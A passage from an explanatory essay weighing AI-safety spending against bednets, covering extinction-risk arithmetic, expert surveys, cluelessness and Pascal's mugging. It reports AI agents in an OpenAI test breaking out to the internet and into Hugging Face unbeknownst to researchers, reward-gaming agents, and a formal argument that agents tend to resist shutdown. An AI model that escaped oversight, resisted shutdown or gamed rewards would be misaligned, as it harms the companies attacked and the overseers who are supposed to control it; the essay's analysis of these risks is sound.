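The second correction is to include the other risks that humanity will still face. Suppose that each century contains v lives and that humanity faces the same risk r in every century. Counting only centuries that humanity gets through, the expected number of lives is

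**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r**

Now suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. Every term in the sum includes the chance of surviving this century, which rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. The new total is v(1 − r + fr) ÷ r, so the gain is

**fr × v ÷ r = fv**

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk gives the programme more to remove but also shortens the future that follows survival. Even a programme that eliminated all risk this century (f = 1) would gain only the value of one century.

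At 10^10 lives per century, a reduction of 1 in 100,000 removes 1/20,000 of a 20% risk and is worth 500,000 lives. The same reduction removes 1/1,000 of a 1% risk and is worth 10 million lives. In each case, 100,000 of these lives belong to the present century, which the example already covers by counting the 83,000 expected lives of people alive today. Later centuries add about 400,000 lives if the risk is 20%, or about 10 million if it is 1%, instead of a billion.

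At a 20% risk, the programme still saves more lives than the nets: 483,000, including the 83,000, compared with 250,000. The nets save more only if the risk exceeds about 37% in every century. But the correction removes the programme's astronomical margin, which had made the comparison look safe against errors in the other factors.

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) shows that, contrary to a common argument, pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, because a dangerous world has a short expected future. Pessimism about AI in particular can have the opposite effect, because the benefit of a $1 billion programme that removes 1% of AI risk grows with that risk. But the benefit can't exceed 1% of a century's value, or 100 million lives, even if AI is the only danger.

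### What this does to estimates for biosecurity

Thorstad applies the corrections to a widely cited estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years, and used three methods to estimate how often such catastrophes would happen. The table gives the cost per year of life saved.

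| Catastrophes expected per century | Original estimate | Risk cut in every century, r = 20% | Risk cut this century only, r = 20% | Risk cut this century only, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $13 to $50 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

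Two figures in the first row seem to be slips. With the stated inputs, $5 should be $0.50, and $13 should be $25, because biological risk can't exceed the total risk of 1%. Neither affects the conclusion.

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health programmes. All of the original ranges include figures below this. If the spending affects only the present century, only the range that combines the highest estimate of biological risk with a total risk of 1% still does. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, so a health ministry would still find some of the other figures acceptable, though not better value than bednets.

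The table also shows that a policy's value depends heavily on whether it lasts. If biosecurity spending lowered the risk in every century, a total risk of 1% would leave the original estimates almost unchanged. A reform that made all later laboratories safer would then be worth about 100 times as much as one that protected only the present century.

### How many people there will be

Thorstad's third correction replaces the number of people a region could support with the number likely to live there. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and fertility is already well below two in most rich countries. He reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. At that rate, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born.

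This is close to the earlier example in which births halve every century and the programme narrowly beats the nets. Adding a 20% risk of extinction in each later century lowers the programme's total to almost exactly the nets' 250,000.

Thorstad doubts that groups with large families will reverse the decline, because fertility is falling in those groups too, children don't reliably copy their parents' preferences, and such groups would need centuries to make up much of the population. These are good reasons not to count on a recovery, but they can't rule one out over thousands of years. He also notes that digital minds designed to value expansion might be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. If so, the largest population estimates depend on digital minds even more than the earlier figures suggested.

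### Whether the danger will soon pass

The main reply to the constant-risk calculation is that risk may not stay constant. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations gaining the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it.

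The hypothesis doesn't have to be likely to matter. A 1% credence that the risk soon falls to almost nothing, leaving 10^14 future lives, adds

**1% × 1/100,000 × 10^14 = 10 million lives**

This is 40 times what the nets save, even if one puts the other 99% of one's credence in a permanent 20% risk. In general, the hypothesis adds roughly a billion lives multiplied by one's credence in it, so most of the disagreement between a billion and 400,000 is about that credence.

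The credence would be lower under MacAskill's prior. If this century were a random draw from 10,000, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most dangerous, and at that credence the hypothesis would add only 100,000 lives. But we know this century isn't a random draw, because humanity first acquired nuclear weapons less than a hundred years ago and is now trying to build machines more capable than itself. A credence of 1% doesn't seem too high, though nobody has measured anything that would establish it.

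Risk also has to fall far and soon. If it settled at 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity would last about 1,000 more centuries on average, a tenth of the time that the estimate of 10^14 lives is based on. To keep most of those lives, risk has to fall to about 1 in 10,000 per century or lower. And if it stays at 20% per century for another ten centuries before falling, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving them.

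Settling other planets probably wouldn't keep existential risk low. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that it protects mainly against local disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and offers limited protection against AI, engineered pathogens or nuclear war. Most of the risks that worry people today were unimaginable a century ago, so later technology may bring others. Greater wisdom might help, but Thorstad notes that every generation would have to keep making sacrifices mostly for the benefit of later ones, and none could punish its successors for stopping. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, concludes that arguments for the time of perils hypothesis that don't appeal to AI are too weak to show that reducing risk has astronomical value.

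### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

AI that reliably does what its developers intend might succeed where the other proposals fail. The constant-risk model assumes that humanity faces the same chance of catastrophe every century, but the risk from building superintelligence may come mostly at the beginning. If the first superintelligent systems are safe and help to keep later ones safe, much of the danger may never return.

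Removing AI risk alone wouldn't secure a long future. In *The Precipice*, Ord put total existential risk this century at about 1 in 6, almost two thirds of it from misaligned superintelligence. That leaves 6 or 7% from everything else. If that risk stayed the same each century, humanity would last only about 15 more centuries on average. Aligned AI would also have to prevent wars, engineered pandemics, and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

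AI could detect new pathogens early, speed up vaccine design, and help rival states check that neither is breaking a treaty. It could also invent weapons faster than defences against them. An AI that faithfully serves one government may make war more likely if that government's rivals expect to lose their independence. Aligning AI with its developers removes one source of catastrophe, but doesn't determine how they will use it.

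Keeping extinction risk low for thousands of centuries would probably take institutions that almost nobody could overturn. The methods for building them could also make a dictatorship permanent. The world with the least extinction risk might therefore be one where a bad regime keeps humanity alive. Anyone who expects AI to end the time of perils also needs a reason to think that life afterwards would be good. Without one, the future lives should count for less.

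Even with these doubts, the hypothesis strengthens the case for AI safety more than the case for work on most other risks. The programme matters only in worlds where someone would otherwise have built an AI that killed everyone. If it succeeds by making that AI safe, humanity survives and has a powerful AI under control. The relevant credence is then the probability that risk falls given such an AI, which should be higher than the unconditional probability. At a credence of 10%, the programme gains about 100 million lives. This advantage wouldn't apply to a programme that succeeded by persuading people not to build the AI.

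### When space settlement outruns later disasters

Tarsney models the same problem with a growing population. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, while work on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by p. After those thousand years, civilisation expands through space in all directions at a constant speed.

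Some later event may cancel the effect of having survived. Another catastrophe could destroy civilisation, or, if humanity had died out, a new species or aliens could take its place. In either case, whether humanity survived the first thousand years no longer makes a difference. If these events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the expected gain is

**p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars reached by time t) × exp(−rt) dt**

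The integral starts a thousand years from now. The number of stars reached grows with the cube of time, because they fill an expanding sphere. The factor exp(−rt) is the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the effect. For any positive r, this factor eventually falls faster than the number of stars grows, but civilisation can become very large before then.

Tarsney deliberately chooses cautious inputs. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. At that rate, the labour that $1 million would buy gives p = 2 × 10^-14. He also assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people. The table shows how much good the work on existential risk then does for every unit of good done by public health.

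| Yearly rate of cancelling events | With space settlement | On Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

With space settlement, reducing existential risk is the better choice if the rate is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. If civilisation stays on Earth, the rate must be below about 1 in 800,000 per century. The settlement column can rise so steeply because a rate ten times lower gives civilisation ten times as long to expand, which lets it occupy a thousand times the volume.

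The assumed speed of expansion also matters. Thorstad argues that settlers would spend time developing each new world before anyone wanted to leave it. If they take a thousand years and then travel five light years, the frontier moves at only 0.5% of the speed of light. The rate then has to be below about 0.145% a century for existential risk work to be the better option.

Since nobody knows the rate r, Tarsney averages over the possibilities. A 1 in 1,000 chance of settlement, combined with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate would then be no higher than 1 in a million a year, is enough to make risk reduction at least 47 times as good as public health. He concludes that longtermism survives the objection if we are willing to rely on such small probabilities, though he is uncomfortable relying on them. He also thinks the relevant future may be thousands or millions of years long rather than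 billions or trillions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, nearly all the expected value comes within the next one to two million years.

These results depend heavily on p. In the example programme, $1 billion lowers extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, so each $1 million lowers it by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure for p. If that improvement lasted through the next thousand years, existential risk work would beat public health even without space settlement, as long as the rate after that stayed below 0.6% a year, or about 45% a century.

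## Estimating how far one decision changes the odds, and in which direction

So far we have assumed that the example programme lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. That number is the product of two guesses: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and how much of that risk $1 billion would remove. Researchers have given their views on the risk in several surveys, but there is very little evidence about what the money would achieve, and the programme might even make a catastrophe more likely.

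### When transformative AI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the institute collected in April and May 2026 from a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, and the superforecasters gave 31.5%. This level of impact is close to the definition of transformative AI. Average expectations had risen among the 264 panellists who had answered the same question nine months earlier.

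The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 25% by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The experts apparently think AI could transform the world before it meets this demanding definition.

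The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. Its median expert also forecast that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks any AI could complete 80% of the time would be ones that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

A much larger group answered a survey by AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date had been 2047 a year earlier. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so it is hard to see how both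 could be right.

Some people inside the companies expect faster progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Clark and Greaves both co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which discusses whether AI will improve itself faster and faster once it takes over AI research.

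### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after screening. One question was how likely advances in AI are to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the same question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

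The medians don't show how widely people disagreed. Answers to the 2023 question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That paper also reports that 241 language models, when asked the question, typically answered 10%. This adds little evidence, because the models learned from what people have written about the subject.

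Estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who worry about AI are presumably more likely to attend such an event. The AI Impacts survey has less of this problem, but it has others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and that different wordings produce very different answers. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

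A 10% answer can't be used directly in the example because the question has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, whereas the programme reduces only the risk of extinction this century. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs a separate explanation. People live in many places under very different conditions, so someone who predicts that everyone will die has to explain why no group would survive or adapt. They don't estimate the probability of extinction.

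Several prominent researchers have recently sounded more alarmed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He also said that nobody knows how to estimate this risk. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Both are informed judgements, but neither comes from a model that others could check.

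### Whether a capable AI would seek power

Many people expect an AI catastrophe because they think a sufficiently capable AI would try to gain power, which is useful for almost any goal. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its leading defences are too weak to support predictions of catastrophe.

Thorstad starts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI that pursues goals, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith argues that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He concludes that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans and end up disempowering humanity completely, which will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad questions whether alignment will be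 that difficult and whether misaligned systems will seek power.

Thorstad's main point is that an agent might not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about humans that they would accept our permanent disempowerment in order to gain power.

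Experiments show AI systems learning the wrong goals. One agent received rewards for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these systems were very simple and that none of the failures was close to the kind on which the argument depends. Language models understand what people mean much better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds.

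That exchange is weak evidence, because a model might answer correctly in conversation but behave differently when it acts on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that during a test its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr, summarising a Bloomberg article. The agents were far more sophisticated than the one with the bucket. But breaking into a company is far short of disempowering humanity, so the incident doesn't refute Thorstad's main point.

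Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. In the best-known model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent has more power when it is in a better position to achieve a range of possible goals. In a simplified case, switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it choose among nine others. If we assign the highest reward to one of the ten outcomes at random, the agent does best by staying on in nine cases out of ten. In this sense, most reward schemes favour resisting shutdown.

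Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most agents will choose to enter it. Engineers could then remove the threat by offering agents a Dreamland. If we instead expect an intelligent agent to see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, counting outcomes is a poor way to predict its behaviour. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and its training makes some values far more likely than others.

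These objections are a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast. They don't show that the risk is tiny, and Thorstad gives no probability of his own. Suppose he persuades someone to give only a 1% chance that both of the steps he questions are true. If they still give 80% to each of Carlsmith's other four steps, assuming the earlier ones hold, the result is

**0.8⁴ × 1% ≈ 0.4%**

This is four times the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume, although it includes disempowerment without extinction. Carlsmith's argument leaves out other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse.

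### Where the 1 in 100,000 comes from

The estimate behind the example programme has six lines:

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe in the next century | 0.1% | Surveys suggesting 1–10%, lowered for caution |
| Share of that risk removed by $1 billion | 1% | Greaves and MacAskill's judgement |
| Reduction in risk per $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | The product of the two lines above |
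| Reduction in risk per $100 | 1 in a trillion | Assumes that benefits are proportional to spending |
| Future lives at stake | 10^14 | Newberry's Earth scenario |
| Lives saved per $100 | 100 | The product of the two lines above |

Some evidence supports the first line. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers and another of participants at a conference on catastrophic risks, both with a median of 5%. They recognise that the conference participants are likely to be unusually worried, but see less of a problem with the survey of AI researchers. The newest median, 10%, is 100 times their assumption of 0.1%, which therefore still looks cautious unless one thinks such surveys are nearly worthless.

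There is no comparable evidence for the 1% on the second line. Greaves and MacAskill rely mostly on the problem being neglected. When they wrote, only one major foundation focused on it, spending less than $30 million a year, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. It's reasonable to expect each dollar to achieve more when so little of the useful work has been done. But the field has had more money than this. Thorstad mentions over $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received for work on existential risk from AI. This 2021 gift of cryptocurrency was worth more than 20 times the major foundation's yearly spending. Greaves and MacAskill expect fairly strongly diminishing returns, so a billion dollars probably achieves less than it would if almost nobody else were funding this work.

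It's also unclear how many possible catastrophes money could prevent. If alignment turns out to be easy, companies may solve it without the government's help. If it is extremely hard, $1 billion may make no difference. The programme matters mainly if the difficulty is somewhere in between, and nobody knows how likely that is.

A higher risk could make up for a less effective programme. If the chance of extinction through AI were 10%, removing 0.01% of that risk would give the same reduction of 1 in 100,000. The table shows how many lives the programme would be expected to save if the reduction were ten or a thousand times smaller. The nets save 250,000 lives in every case.

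| Reduction in extinction risk | 10^14 future lives | 10% chance that other risks soon almost vanish | Risk stays at 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 100 million | 483,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 10 million | 48,300 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 483 |

If humanity's long future is otherwise secure, the programme still beats the nets when it is a thousand times less effective than assumed. But if the background risk stays high, a tenfold overestimate of its effectiveness is enough to put the nets well ahead. The size of the effect therefore matters most to people who doubt that civilisation will last.

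### What others would have done anyway

A programme's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a foundation would have paid for 90% of the same research, the government's billion lowers the risk by only 1 in a million. People who discuss careers call this *replaceability*. A researcher who takes a safety job may do valuable work, but someone almost as good might have taken it instead. The researcher's effect is how much better they do the job than the other candidate would have, plus the value of whatever the other candidate does instead.

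Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against a status quo in which the money is wasted. This makes it easy to compare two uses of the same money, but it leaves out how other people respond. If the government pays for the research, the foundation keeps its money and may spend it on other safety work. The government has then indirectly paid for that work, so the loss may be much smaller than 90%. The estimate for the nets needs the same correction, because another donor might have bought them.

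The programme's effect also depends on timing. Suppose it discovers in 2030 what companies would have discovered in 2035. The discovery helps only if it changes something in those five years, most obviously by preventing a dangerous system that would otherwise have appeared. If Clark is right about how soon AI will build its own successors, AI may also soon do much of the safety research that people do today. Paying people to do it now would then mostly produce results that AI would soon have produced anyway, unless those results are needed to make the AI trustworthy.

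AI companies use the same reasoning to justify building systems they consider dangerous. They say that if they stopped, less careful rivals would continue. If so, one company's decision to continue adds less danger than it seems to. But rivals might also have done much of that company's safety research, so a company that discounts its harms for this reason should discount its benefits too.

### When concern about AI makes it more dangerous

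People who feared superintelligence helped to create the companies now racing to build it. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men founded OpenAI with others later that year, and the email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted a greater focus on safety founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Altman has also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning about superintelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

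The belief that AI will transform the world can itself cause a race. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that this belief creates pressure to gain the advantages of being first. It traces the idea to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligence first because they had so much to gain. The claim that the stakes are cosmic could strengthen this pressure, because someone who thinks the first superintelligence will determine the future of the galaxy has more reason to fear coming second.

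Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming with or without it, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier, where they can study the most capable systems and set standards that others might copy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are stuck in a race to build the technology first, according to International Business Times. Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the company made AI safer without speeding it up much. But nobody can observe how quickly Google and OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic as a competitor, so we can't tell from the historical record whether it did.

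Technical safety research can have mixed effects too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful, and ChatGPT's success attracted enormous investment. Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that it accelerated AI only modestly and was a necessary step towards work on harder safety problems.

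The Hugging Face break-in is another ambiguous case. Tests like the one OpenAI was running can reveal dangerous abilities before a model's release, but this one led to an attack on a real company. Insider.gr reports that Altman later told his staff he was open to slowing development, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown. The incident might have reduced the overall risk if it made companies more careful, but it was probably just harmful if they lose interest after a few months.

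Now suppose the example programme has a probability q of raising the risk by 1 in 100,000 and otherwise lowers it by the same amount. The expected long-run gain is

**(1 − 2q) × 1 billion lives**

With a 45% chance of backfiring, the programme still has an expected gain of 100 million lives, 400 times what the nets save. The nets are better only if q is above about 49.99%. But this assumes that a backfire would do as much harm as success would do good. If it would do ten times as much, the nets are better once q exceeds about 9%. A huge future population doesn't help the programme here, because it makes both the possible benefit and the possible harm larger.

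### When nobody can tell whether an action helps

Everyday actions have long-run effects that nobody can foresee. The philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Hitler. Sparing her seems obviously right, yet it has terrible consequences. Even a trip to the shops can change who is born centuries later. Lenman concluded that we have almost no idea which of our actions have the best overall consequences, and he took this as an objection to judging actions by their overall consequences.

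Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases are harmless. If, as far as you know, going shopping is just as likely as staying at home to lead to a future tyrant, the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*, and you can choose between the options by comparing their foreseeable effects.

A decision involves *complex cluelessness* when we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and it isn't clear how to weigh them. The history of AI safety seems to fit, since founding a safety-focused company can improve safety research and also intensify competition. These effects involve different mechanisms, so there is no reason to think they are equally strong, and our uncertainty about them doesn't make them cancel.

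Greaves and MacAskill think that funding AI safety research isn't like Lenman's bandit case, because its main expected effect is the intended one of making AI safer. They say it would be too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than making things worse. That seems right as an answer to simple cluelessness. It's less convincing against complex cluelessness, because a critic can say that the evidence doesn't show which outcome is more likely, or which would have the larger effect, without claiming that the two are equally likely.

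Mogensen develops this worry using *imprecise probabilities*. If the evidence is too poor to support one number, a reasonable person might use a set of probability assignments. A permissive rule called maximality rules out an option only if some alternative does better on every assignment in the set. Suppose the assignments that seem reasonable put the programme's effect anywhere between raising extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 and lowering it by the same amount. Its long-run value then ranges from minus a billion lives to plus a billion, and maximality permits the government either to fund it or to buy nets.

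Bed nets also have long-run effects, so funding them doesn't avoid the problem. Saving children from malaria affects population, economic growth and politics, and perhaps eventually how countries manage AI. Mogensen argues that, on these assumptions, we can't even say that giving to an effective malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. Most people would find that very hard to accept, which might be a reason to reject the permissive rule or to doubt that our probabilities should be as imprecise as the argument assumes.

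Greaves and MacAskill don't take a position on whether imprecise probabilities are ever rational. They reply that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than the 0.025 that the nets save. With 10^14 future lives, the figure would be that low if the risk of an AI catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. They admit that they are less sure of this claim about sets than they are that 0.001 would be unreasonable as a single best estimate. Their example tests only whether the benefit could be very small, so it doesn't address the view that the effect could reasonably be negative.

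### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Sometimes we can't even list the outcomes that matter. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, while missing the enormous value of bringing forward the scientific and industrial revolutions. We probably overlook things of similar importance. Philosophers call it *conscious unawareness* when we know we are missing relevant considerations but don't know what they are.

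Greaves and MacAskill think that ordinary expected value calculations can handle possibilities we haven't thought of, because a model can include a catch-all category for them. Learning about these possibilities might change our estimate, but so might any other missing information, and we still have to choose using what we know. They add that their argument requires only one sufficiently good option, so it doesn't matter if nobody has thought of better ones.

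It is hard to know what value to give the catch-all category. Suppose the mechanisms we know about give the programme an expected gain of a billion lives. That estimate stands if the unknown mechanisms have an expected value of zero, but the programme is harmful in expectation if their value is minus 2 billion. Past surprises in AI, such as safety concerns leading to new competitors, weren't obviously balanced between good and bad, so our lack of information may not justify choosing zero. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that unawareness should make our estimates so imprecise that impartial altruists often can't say which action has better consequences overall. His view leads to the same kind of paralysis as Mogensen's argument. Anyone who thinks that some interventions are clearly better than others will suspect that it sets too high a standard for our estimates.

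### Ways to decide anyway

One response is to make a best guess and act on it. If a government thinks the programme has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, the expected gain is 20 million lives, 80 times what the nets save. This method always gives an answer, but the answer depends on a difference of two percentage points that nobody could defend with evidence. An official who reversed the two numbers would reach the opposite conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy for the complaint that such probabilities are arbitrary, and they consider better estimates a particularly important subject for research.

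Another response is to look for actions that seem good under many assumptions. Suppose the programme could develop more capable AI agents for safety research, with an estimated effect between minus 500 million and plus 2 billion lives. Or it could help companies detect when their models break out of a test, with an estimated effect between 1 million and 20 million lives. A cautious government would choose detection, even though its best case is 100 times smaller. This approach helps when people can agree on the main ways a project might backfire. It doesn't fully solve the problem of unawareness, since an action that looks good in every scenario we have listed might still do harm in one we haven't.

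Governments could also pay for research before choosing. Suppose the programme is equally likely to save or cost a billion lives in expectation, and a study has a 60% chance of correctly identifying which. If the government funds the programme only when the study supports it, the expected gain is

**0.5 × 0.6 × 1 billion − 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 billion = 100 million lives**

Even a rather unreliable study is worth far more than the nets in this case. Greaves and MacAskill use the same idea to strengthen their argument. It would fail because the far future is beyond our influence only if no available action could help and research were almost certain never to find one that does. But the calculation works only if we have reason to believe that the study is right more often than wrong, and someone who is clueless about AI safety in general may be just as clueless about that.

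Saving the money would allow more time to learn. Greaves and MacAskill suggest a public fund that pays out once a good enough opportunity appears. Even a 90% chance that a later government misuses the fund within a century amounts to a risk of only about 2% a year, and they think the returns would exceed that. They also point out that some institutions last a very long time. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and by 1990 the two funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million.

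For AI, such a fund would have to pay out before anyone builds the systems the government is worried about, and estimates of that date range from 2028 to the end of the century. The government could instead pay for a two-year study and set a date for deciding, even if the results are still unclear by then. If it waited until the uncertainty was gone, it would probably never fund the programme.

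## Deciding how to treat small probabilities of vast outcomes

Even if the estimate of 1 in 100,000 is right, the example programme will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, while the nets will almost certainly save about 250,000 people. The programme comes out ahead because we multiply probability by value, so a large enough outcome can make up for a probability however small. Greaves and MacAskill discuss an extreme case, in which one option has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people and the other is certain to save 1,000. The first option saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the second, but anyone who chooses it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die.

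### Pascal's mugging

In a 2009 story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money the next day. Pascal refuses, so the mugger raises his offer. When Pascal puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 1,000, the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal replies that this larger repayment is even less likely, but the mugger points out that, for any probability above zero, some finite reward would make the bet worthwhile. The mugger finally promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal gave the mugger a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of keeping this promise, Pascal's expected gain would be 1,000 happy days. An archived article, *Pascal's mugging*, credits that name to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

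Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable. If his credence always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no offer would tempt him, but it's hard to justify such a strict rule for every possible offer. He could also claim simple cluelessness, since keeping his wallet is just as likely to bring him a vast reward from someone else. That is a good reply to a stranger with no evidence, but a weaker objection to the AI programme.

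### Fifty thousand attractive trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem doesn't depend on muggers or on the expected value formula. In its example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then keeps offering new tickets, each with ten times as many years as the one before and a 0.1% lower chance of working.

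| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks too good to refuse, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three awkward features:

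- *Fanaticism*, which they call recklessness. For any certain good, some tiny chance of a sufficiently large good is better.
- *Timidity*. At some point, no gain, however large, makes up for a slight loss of probability.
- *Non-transitivity*. A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If you give up transitivity, you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first. You might then pay a little for each trade, pay again to swap the last ticket for the first, and be ready to repeat the cycle.

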